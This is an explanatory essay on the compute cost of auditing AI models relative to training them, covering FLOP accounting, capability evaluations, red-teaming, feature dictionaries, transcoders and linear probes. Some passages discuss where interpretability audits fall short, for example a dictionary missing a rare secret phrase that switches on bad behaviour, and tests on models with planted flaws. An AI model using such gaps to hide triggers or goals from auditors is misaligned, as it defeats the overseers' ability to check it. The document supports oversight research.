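# How much compute should go to auditing an AI model, relative to training it

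## What is being compared and how compute is counted

Developers train a large language model by passing an enormous quantity of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing those numbers step by step until the network predicts text well. Nobody designs the result line by line, and nobody can tell by reading the parameters what the finished model can do or how it will behave in situations its developers never tried. Before release, developers and sometimes outside evaluators therefore audit the model by looking inside it, testing its abilities and trying to make it misbehave. Auditing runs on the same kind of chips as training, so it uses computing time that could otherwise go to training.

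When a training run ends, the developer has to decide how much more compute to use for checking the model, while researchers wait to run experiments on the same chips. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model, the company measured the model's hacking skills, checked it against its own safety policy and ran a wide assessment of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Because the model was so much more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic decided not to make it generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Findings about a model can evidently change a decision worth a great deal of money, which is a reason to pay for tests but doesn't settle how many to run.

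### What counts as an audit

An audit is any examination of a trained model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or hidden goals. There are three kinds of audit, which use compute in rather different ways.

Interpretability means looking for these things inside the model. While a model processes text, numbers called activations pass between its layers. One common method is to train a small extra network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a few active features. This produces a feature dictionary, a large set of directions in the activations, each of which researchers hope stands for one concept. Training these networks can take a lot of compute. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of feature dictionaries, took about 15% as much compute as training one of the models it covers.

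Capability evaluation tests what a model can do, with a focus on dangerous skills such as hacking. The evaluator sets tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, lets the model work and counts the successes. Nearly all the compute goes into running the model, so the total depends on the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may use on one task before the evaluator stops it.

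In red-teaming, people or other models try to make a model behave badly. An attacking model uses compute in addition to what the target uses. Human attackers use very little compute but cost a lot in salaries. A search that has found nothing has no natural end, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

Once a model is on sale, developers also monitor its use, for instance by having a second model screen conversations for misuse. This spending continues for as long as customers use the model and grows with the number of customers. It is not part of the audit share, which is the compute or money spent on auditing a model divided by what the developer spent on training it.

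### FLOP, tokens, GPU-hours and dollars

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Large training runs take more than 10²⁵ of them. Text comes in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of an English word. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, and chips are what developers buy or rent, so GPU-hours are the bridge from FLOP to dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cross it with this formula:

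cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. The estimates use the Nvidia H800, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

*Estimation*, the methods page for the model database of Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, explains two rules of thumb for counting FLOP. When a model reads or writes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training needs that forward pass and also a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. The total is about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for a training run on D tokens. Meta reports that Llama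 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Now suppose an audit does nothing but run the model, on T tokens in total. It costs 2NT, and its share of the final training run, the run that produced the released model, is

2NT ÷ 6ND = T ÷ 3D

The ratio of testing compute to training compute depends only on the ratio of test tokens to training tokens, not on the model's size. Each test token takes a third as much compute as a training token because it needs no backward pass.

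If a model is trained on 30 trillion tokens and evaluators run 39 billion test tokens (some 29 billion words), the tests use about 0.04% as much compute as the final training run. This is 39 billion ÷ 90 trillion, because training takes three times as much compute per token as testing. To reach 1%, the evaluators would have to run 900 billion tokens, 23 times as many. If the model has 100 billion parameters, training takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the tests take 7.8 × 10²¹. At 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, training takes 17 million GPU-hours and costs $34 million, while the tests take 7,300 GPU-hours and cost about $15,000.

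### Where the token ratio misleads

The most serious error is probably in that last step, because tests rarely use hardware as well as training does. Training processes many thousands of tokens at once, but a model that is writing produces them one at a time, and the chip's arithmetic units sit idle while it fetches the parameters from memory for each token. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical utilisation for large training runs. For reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes many attempts and learns from the ones that score well, Denain and Wu assume only 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. Tests resemble that stage. If the tests above ran at 5% utilisation, they would take 44,000 GPU-hours and cost about $88,000, which is 0.26% of the final run in dollars but still 0.04% in FLOP. Running many tests in parallel recovers some of the lost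 utilisation.

The 2N rule also underestimates the compute for long texts, because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the tokens before it. Epoch AI's list of compute per layer shows that this work grows with the length of the text. For a plain transformer layer, it adds a fraction L ÷ 6W to the compute per token, where L is the number of earlier tokens used and W is the width of the layer. In a model 10,000 numbers wide, a token that comes 60,000 tokens into a task takes twice as much compute as the rule gives. Most training text is shorter than that, while a hacking test can easily run longer, so the ratio tends to understate auditing's share.

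Counting reinforcement learning lowers the share instead, because D normally covers only the text used in pre-training, the main stage in which the model learns to predict text. In 2025, Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. Adding that fifth to the denominator reduces the share from 0.043% to 0.036%. The same group expected reinforcement learning to make up most of the compute used to train frontier models before long. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, the simple formula will give a share twice as high as it should be.

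Many current models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters in both training and testing, and it cancels as before. If a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, using the full count for only training or only testing changes the ratio by a factor of 20.

No version of the formula covers audits that involve training, such as building a feature dictionary or fine-tuning a copy of the model to bring out a hidden skill. That training needs a separate count, at six FLOP per parameter per token for whatever is being trained.

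### The denominator decides the answer

A developer uses far more compute than the final training run takes. It also tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases. R&D compute includes all of this and the final runs, but not the compute used to serve customers.

Developers rarely publish the split. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu used the filings to extend an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. They listed each company's released models, shifting the window by one quarter because models are trained before they are released. They took the models' training FLOP mostly from Epoch AI's database, converted them to dollars with the formula above, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price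 and the uncertain FLOP counts. The last column below applies their percentages to an audit that costs 10% of the final runs.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Final runs as a share of it | A 10% audit of the final runs, as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 1.2% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 2.3% |

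The same audit can correctly be reported as 10% or about 1%, depending on the denominator, so a percentage is almost meaningless unless its denominator is stated.

The estimates are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's figure drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's filing counts fees to outside computing providers but not the company's own hardware, so its true percentage may be lower. All three percentages are also shares of spending rather than of FLOP. Final runs would probably make up a larger share of FLOP, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting.

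Compute for the final training run can fall while total R&D compute rises. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, while the company's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The same audit would therefore have used a larger share of final-run compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but a smaller share of R&D compute.

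The better denominator depends on the use. Final-run compute is more convenient for comparing how thoroughly different developers check their models, because outsiders can estimate it and it belongs to a single model. R&D compute is closer to what auditing displaces, because an hour of compute taken from auditing would most likely go to another experiment.

### What a frontier run costs now

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an Epoch AI summary that was still online in September 2026. An Epoch AI list from about mid-2025 puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The largest run is probably bigger by now, because leading developers seldom disclose such figures and the training compute of frontier language models is growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

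*The price of the frontier* (Poleg) tracks the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database. As of July 2026, that run had an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4. These estimates spread the purchase price of the chips over the run and add the cost of energy. Renting chips for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at 30 to 50% utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, would cost between $420 million and $1.4 billion, which is a similar order of magnitude.

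These training compute figures are uncertain, and so is any audit share calculated from them. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from the model's test scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. Epoch AI labels its entry for Claude Opus 4 "speculative", meaning a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 in either direction. With that much uncertainty in training compute, a calculated audit share of 1% could be as low as 0.03% or as high as 31%.

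Even so, a large audit would cost little compared with Anthropic's total spending on compute. An audit costing 10% of a $500 million final training run would cost $50 million. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third of it going to customers. The audit would be 0.6% of that bill. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, and the same audit would have been 0.5% of that.

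### Rules for the accounts

Calculating the audit share still requires deciding which computing belongs to which model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) sets out rules for this. The rules are meant for laws that apply only to models above a certain training cost, but most of them also apply to the audit share.

The most common difficulty is deciding how to count experiments that contribute to several models. A developer may run one small test of a new training method and use what it learned in four models. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a project uses, including abandoned branches and models trained only for comparison, though they admit that basic research remains a grey area. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, had recommended leaving out discarded branches, which Casper and colleagues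 regard as a loophole. Auditing compute is also hard to divide between models, because a test suite built once may serve ten of them, and counting all of it toward the first would overstate how much auditing that model received.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, can greatly reduce the training compute against which an audit is measured. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the teacher's training compute. An audit that used 1% of the teacher's training compute would therefore equal 33% of the student's, though the two models can do nearly the same things. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs below $6 million without counting the stronger model that had helped to teach it. They would count the teacher's training compute, but would leave out a model that the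 developer downloaded free from someone else, mainly because nobody can reconstruct how much compute it took. This is sensible for their purpose, but a company that lightly adapts an open model could then report an audit share above 100%. A similar question is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget.

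Some audits also improve the product. A hacking test shows a developer where the model is weak at programming, and transcripts of successful attacks become training material for the next version. Casper and colleagues would let developers exempt work from the training count only if it reduces risks to society and does not make the model more capable. They acknowledge that this line is hard to draw and that developers have a motive to pass off capability research as safety research, which critics call safetywashing. A developer subject to both a training-compute threshold and an auditing minimum could relabel such research as auditing, which would lower its training count and raise its audit count.

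They propose an itemised report, open to inspection, that justifies every exemption and estimate. They also want separate thresholds for money and compute, since a developer can substitute one for the other. That seems right for audits too, because a month of human red-teaming uses very little compute but may be one of the larger expenses. If audit spending were itemised by purpose and in both dollars and FLOP, an outsider could leave out the dual-purpose work and divide the rest by whichever training figure suits the question.

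## The cost of training feature dictionaries

Training feature dictionaries for a model can take 0.01% of the compute used to train the model, 15% of it, or many times more than all of it. The amount depends mostly on the number of layers the dictionaries cover and the rarity of the concepts they must capture. The 6ND rule applies to dictionaries because they are also trained.

### How researchers make a dictionary

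In Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about 9 billion parameters, the activations for one token are 3,584 numbers, which every layer updates. A single number rarely represents a single concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that each concept is a direction in the space of activations, and that a model fits in far more directions than it has numbers by letting them overlap slightly. Only a few concepts matter for any one token, so it should be possible to explain each token's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list, which a sparse autoencoder learns.

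The work starts with running the model on ordinary text, usually billions of tokens, and recording the activations at a chosen place. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, recorded them at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 9B. One site follows attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Another follows the MLP, the part that processes each token separately. The last is the residual stream, the running total that each layer passes to the next. They shuffled the activations, saved them to disk and then trained an autoencoder for each site. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

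f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the recorded activation. The encoder matrix E turns it into f, which has one entry for every feature in the dictionary, and the function σ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The decoder matrix D multiplies each remaining entry by that feature's direction and adds up the results to produce x̂, a copy of the original activation. The vectors b and c are small learned corrections. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

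‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the copy's error, and the second is the number of active features multiplied by a penalty, λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could make an excellent copy out of thousands of meaningless directions. A high penalty leaves few active features but makes the copy worse. Nobody knows the right balance, so researchers usually train several versions with different penalties, which multiplies the compute required.

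Training a dictionary produces directions without labels. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what the passages have in common. If that took 2,000 tokens per feature and the labelling model had 9 billion parameters, labelling 30 million features would take about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.25% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute. A frontier model would give better labels but use much more compute.

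### The price of one dictionary

One of the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries has 131,072 features and covers one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The encoder and decoder each have 3,584 × 131,072 parameters, which makes 0.94 billion together. Lieberum and colleagues trained it on 8 billion tokens, so the training took

6 × 0.94 billion × 8 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Google trained the model itself on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule. The dictionary took 0.01% of that amount.

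The hardware figures confirm this. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, at 50.8% utilisation. A TPUv3 has a peak speed of about 1.23 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so one batch took 2.25 × 10¹³ FLOP. Training on eight billion tokens takes 1.95 million batches, or 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and about 24 hours on those chips. On rented Nvidia chips at the same utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the dictionary would cost about $50 to train.

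This estimate leaves out the compute needed to run the model and get its activations. A full pass through Gemma 2 9B takes 18 billion FLOP per token, compared with 5.6 billion for training a dictionary. For a single dictionary in a middle layer, researchers could stop the model halfway, but including that half pass would still raise the total from 0.01% to almost 0.03% of the model's training compute. One full pass gives activations for all 126 sites, so if a developer wants dictionaries for all of them, running the model adds negligible compute per dictionary.

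Storage is a bigger problem. Each activation consists of 3,584 four-byte numbers, so 8 billion of them fill about 100 tebibytes for one site. Training uses more than a gibibyte of data per second, so Lieberum and colleagues had to build shared servers that let several training jobs use the same disk reads. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. This must depend on Google's own disk prices. One pass of 8 billion tokens through Gemma 2 9B takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $160 of rented chip time at 50% utilisation, and an outsider could hardly rent 100 tebibytes for weeks for $16.

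Much of this storage now looks unnecessary. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B, varying the number of distinct training tokens while keeping the total fixed. Dictionaries trained on few distinct activations were clearly worse, but beyond a certain number, adding more distinct activations made almost no difference. In runs of 1.28 billion tokens, a dictionary of about 16,000 features needed only 20 to 40 million distinct activations to come within 0.005 of the best explained variance (the fraction of the variation in activations that the copy reproduces), which cuts storage by a factor of 32 to 64. A dictionary of about 128,000 features needed 160 to 320 million, which cuts storage by a factor of only four to eight. If 160 to 320 million were also enough for Gemma Scope's longer runs, each site would need 2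 to 4 tebibytes instead of 100. Repeating activations reduces storage and the compute for running the model, but not the compute for training the autoencoder.

### How 0.01% becomes 15%

Gemma Scope contains over 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity penalties. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the compute used to train them at 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of GPT-3's. These figures agree, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which makes 20% of its training compute 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, and 15% of Gemma 2 9B's is 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. The suite also took up about 20 pebibytes of storage.

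The list of released dictionaries is detailed enough to recalculate most of this total. The table below applies the formula to one version of each dictionary.

| Dictionaries | Number | Training FLOP, one version of each | Share of Gemma 2 9B's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,072 features, all layers and sites | 126 | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, about 1 million features, three layers | 3 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 0.5% |
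| Gemma 2 9B, all others | 136 | 0.8 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all sizes | 163 | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 0.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B, three layers | 3 | 0.2 × 10²¹ | 0.04% |
| Total | 431 | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.7% |

Counting 2,000 versions instead of 431, and assuming Google DeepMind trained about the same number of versions of each, brings the total to 12.5%. Running the models to collect the activations adds about 0.2%. The remaining two or three percentage points probably went to tuning, failed runs, and versions beyond the 2,000. Covering every layer and site therefore multiplied the compute by about 100, adding other dictionary sizes and models doubled it, and varying the penalty multiplied it by almost five. An auditor who already knew the right penalty could avoid most of that last increase.

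Three dictionaries in the second row took over a third as much compute to train as the 126 in the first. Each has eight times as many features and was trained on twice as many tokens, so it took 16 times as much compute as a dictionary in the first row.

The dictionaries are also much larger than the model they describe. A set with P parameters in total, trained on T tokens, takes this share of the compute of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

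6PT ÷ 6ND = (P ÷ N) × (T ÷ D)

The 126 dictionaries in the first row have 118 billion parameters, 13 times as many as Gemma 2 9B. They took little compute to train only because they were trained on a thousandth as much text as the model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a similar release for seven Qwen models, has dictionaries of about 80,000 features for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. A set with one dictionary per layer has about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model, and the release contains two such sets with different numbers of active features.

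The 15% figure is somewhat misleading as an audit share, because it compares the compute for three models' dictionaries with the compute for training one model. On the assumptions above, the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B alone took about 9% of its training compute. Those for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on only 2 trillion tokens, took around 40% of its training compute.

Google DeepMind also left out the compute for generating distillation labels, the predictions of a larger model that Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate. If that larger model had 27 billion parameters, running it on 8 trillion tokens would have taken 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as training Gemma 2 9B. Including this in the training compute would halve the 15% figure.

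At 50% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, 6.5 × 10²² FLOP cost only about $73,000. But Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024. For a $500 million training run, 15% would be $75 million.

### Dictionaries that span layers

An ordinary dictionary describes what a model represents at one site but shows little about how the model computed it. Transcoders are a variant meant to show that computation. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, again using only a few active features. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace which features influence which others.

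In a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used on Anthropic's models, a feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer l is therefore a sum over every layer up to that point:

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) f(1) + D(2→l) f(2) + … + D(l→l) f(l)

A cross-layer transcoder needs one feature instead of ten for a concept that persists through ten layers. However, it needs more decoder matrices, because each layer has one for itself and one for every later layer. A model with 42 layers needs 903 of them, compared with 42 if each layer has a separate transcoder. If the number of features per layer stays the same, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the training compute.

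Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much compute it would take to train such transcoders for two Gemma models. The last two columns compare their estimates with the compute used to train the models themselves, again calculated with the 6ND rule.

| Model | Features | Tokens | Training FLOP of the transcoder | H100-hours | Training FLOP of the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 | 3.1 × 10²² | 1.2% |
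| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 1.6% |

The formula roughly reproduces these numbers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and activation vectors of length 2,304, so each feature needs one encoder vector and on average about 13 decoder vectors of that length. Two million features therefore have 65 billion parameters, and training them on a billion tokens takes 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour, the two transcoders would cost about $420 and $7,700.

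Real runs are likely to take more GPU-hours, because Ameisen and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which outside researchers may not reach. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports training a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features on 300 million tokens for Llama 3.2 1B, which took 17 hours on eight H100 chips. By the standard formula, the job needed 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 8% of what the chips could have done in that time. At 8% utilisation, the Gemma 2 9B transcoder would take about 24,000 H100-hours.

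The other reason is that researchers may want a much larger transcoder than the one in the estimate. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and used about 16 billion tokens. The compute needed is proportional to the number of features times the number of tokens, and that product is 32 times as large as in their Gemma 2 9B estimate. Training a transcoder of that size for Gemma 2 9B would take about half as much compute as training the model itself. The share for Haiku is unknown because Anthropic has not published the model's size.

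Sparse kernels, low-level chip code that skips multiplications by zero, can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. A standard training step multiplies the whole decoder matrix by f, although nearly all the entries of f are zero. A sparse kernel looks up only the directions of the active features and adds them together. Fetching scattered data is slow, so this is faster only when few features are active. In tests by Draye and colleagues, the threshold was around 100 active features for a dictionary 32 times as wide as the activations. Their software switches to the sparse method automatically below the threshold, which their Llama run crossed a third of the way through. Ameisen and colleagues did not use sparse kernels, but they estimated that these could in principle cut the FLOP by a factor of up to half the number of layers, which would be 21 for Gemma 2 9B.

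*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025) is Google DeepMind's suite of feature dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has autoencoders at three sites and a transcoder, in versions with about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and four layers of each model also have some larger dictionaries. The suite includes versions for the chat models, and crosscoders, which are dictionaries that each describe four layers together. With sparse kernels, the compute needed for a multi-layer dictionary grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. McDougall and colleagues also initialized each multi-layer dictionary from trained single-layer ones, which are faster to train. They still describe the multi-layer versions as needing much more compute, which is probably why only the two smallest models, with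 270 million and 1 billion parameters, have transcoders that span all layers.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announcement (2025) gives about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, but no compute total. If each parameter was trained on 8 billion tokens, as most in the first Gemma Scope suite were, training a trillion would take about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 2% of the training compute of Gemma 3 27B, which Google trained on 14 trillion tokens. This is only a guess, since the parameter count could be well over a trillion and sparse kernels would have reduced the compute needed to train some of them.

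### How much of the model a dictionary captures

These figures are for dictionaries whose size researchers chose, usually to fit their budget. Researchers have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, so it is hard to say whether these dictionaries are good enough.

Checking a dictionary's quality also takes compute. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable? (2026)*, training one set of dictionaries took about 48 H100-hours, while testing snapshots of 16 dictionaries at many points during training took 500 to 650. A developer would normally test only the finished dictionaries, at roughly two to three H100-hours each. This adds little to the compute needed to train a large dictionary, but a noticeable amount for a small one.

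The usual measure is the error of the copy, divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. A perfect dictionary would score 0 and a useless one 1. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of many sizes on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked for the lowest error at each compute budget. They fitted this curve:

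L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084

L is the error, and C is the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of GPT-4's pre-training compute. The 0.09 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. It may come from noise or from structure in the activations that a sum of directions cannot express.

| Compute for the dictionary, as a fraction of GPT-4's pre-training | Error | Error that more compute could remove |
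|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The exponent is so small that halving the removable part of the error takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.084) times as much compute, or almost 4,000 times. According to the curve, even a dictionary trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would leave 15% of the variation in a single layer unexplained.

The bottom rows of the table deserve little trust because the data run only from about a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The last row therefore extrapolates by a factor of 100,000. Gao and colleagues also call this way of training "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. A dictionary is meant to find meaningful features, but a larger one can make a better copy simply because it has more directions to choose from. An auditor might therefore find most of what matters with a mediocre copy, and a good copy doesn't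 guarantee finding it.

Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries until the error stopped falling, regardless of compute. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew as the number of features to the power 0.65. Since compute is proportional to features times tokens, a dictionary with ten times as many features would take about 45 times as much compute. They expect the token requirement to rise faster at some point, because otherwise each feature would eventually have almost no examples to learn from.

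Larger models also need larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on a series of models built like GPT-4, keeping the number of active features the same. The larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A dictionary size that works for a small model is therefore a poor guide to the size a frontier model needs.

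A more telling test is to replace the original activations with the dictionary's copy and let the model continue. The largest dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens. By one common measure it recovered 98.2% of the model's performance, but the baseline for that measure is the model with those activations deleted, which performs very badly. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the copy in place, and found that it was 10% of GPT-4's training compute. An auditor who studies GPT-4 only through this dictionary is therefore studying roughly a model trained with a tenth of the compute, and could miss some of the dangerous abilities that GPT-4 has and the smaller model lacks.

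OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4, so the compute used to train that dictionary, which covers one layer, is uncertain. If GPT-4's activations were as wide as GPT-3's, with 12,288 numbers, the training would take 9.4 × 10²² FLOP by the standard formula, or about 0.45% of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Gao and colleagues used sparse kernels, which can cut compute by up to a factor of six for an ordinary autoencoder, so the real figure may have been below 0.1%.

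### What finding everything would cost

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the largest dictionary lacked features for some concepts that the model knew. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but that dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

Whether a dictionary contained a concept depended mainly on how often the concept appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with roughly N live features, meaning features that ever activate, had about an even chance of containing a concept that made up one in N tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features, because 65% of its features never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this rule, a feature for something that appears once in a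 billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. If the autoencoder needs a certain number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features, and the compute in proportion to the square of that number.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They wrote that finding all the features in all layers would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They called this untenable and said that the field must find far more efficient algorithms. Their compute comparison was a judgement made without a calculation or an estimate of how many features Sonnet has.

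Gemma Scope's largest dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B have about a million features and were trained on 16 billion tokens. By a rough calculation, a dictionary with a billion features would have 7.2 trillion parameters. If the training data grew in proportion to the number of features, training the dictionary would take 16 trillion tokens and 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1,600 times the compute Google used to train the model. If the data grew only as slowly as in OpenAI's experiments, it would take about 140 times the model's training compute. Both estimates are for one site in one layer.

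Nobody knows whether a model of that size has a billion features in a layer, and an auditor may not need a separate feature for each rare concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. But auditors have reason to care about rare things, such as a secret phrase that switches on bad behaviour and might hardly ever appear in ordinary text.

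Several methods have reduced the compute needed to train feature dictionaries since 2024. Gao and colleagues cut the proportion of dead features to 7% in their largest dictionary, which wastes much less compute. *ScopeSAE (2026)* describes a single autoencoder for several layers, so the number of training runs no longer grows with the number of layers. It uses one extra backward pass through the model to score how much each layer matters, and training it on 100 million tokens from Llama 3.2 1B took about eight hours on one chip. Cross-layer transcoders also avoid learning the same concept again in each layer. Ameisen and colleagues found them at least as good as separate transcoders trained with the same compute, though their largest one for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original model only about half the time.

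Training repeatedly on a small stock of activations is the only saving that could make an audit worse. Koriagin and colleagues note that repetition cannot teach the autoencoder a feature that is missing from the stock. If tokens are independent, a feature that occurs on average once in a billion tokens has a 73% chance of being absent from 320 million of them, compared with 0.03% for 8 billion. The averages they used to judge quality would barely change if the autoencoder missed such a feature.

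Suppose that one shared dictionary could replace the separate ones for every layer without growing, and that sparse kernels reduced compute by the full factor of six. Training a dictionary of a billion features for Gemma 2 9B would then take between 24 and 270 times the compute used to train the model, depending on how fast the data has to grow. The same compute as the model's training would be enough for roughly 60 to 150 million features. Anthropic's judgement still holds on these assumptions, unless the model has fewer features than that or somebody finds a method whose compute grows more slowly with the number of features.

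## Cheaper ways to look inside a model, and what they find

Several methods of looking inside a model take less than 0.1% of the compute used to train it, far less than a large suite of feature dictionaries takes. Most only help with a question the auditor already has in mind. In most published comparisons, these methods have done at least as well as dictionaries. But in the largest test on models with planted flaws, the best results came from better prompting, which doesn't use the model's internals.

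### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether a user intends harm. The auditor runs the model on texts with known answers, records the activations at one layer and fits a list of weights, w, and a number, b:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the average activation over the tokens of a text, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the "yes" texts and close to 0 for the others.

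Training a probe takes almost no compute. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one on Gemma 2 9B using 4,046 labelled prompts. If the prompts averaged 200 tokens, running the model on them took about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is 0.000003% of the model's training compute and costs about two cents. Training one Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 features took 3,000 times as much compute.

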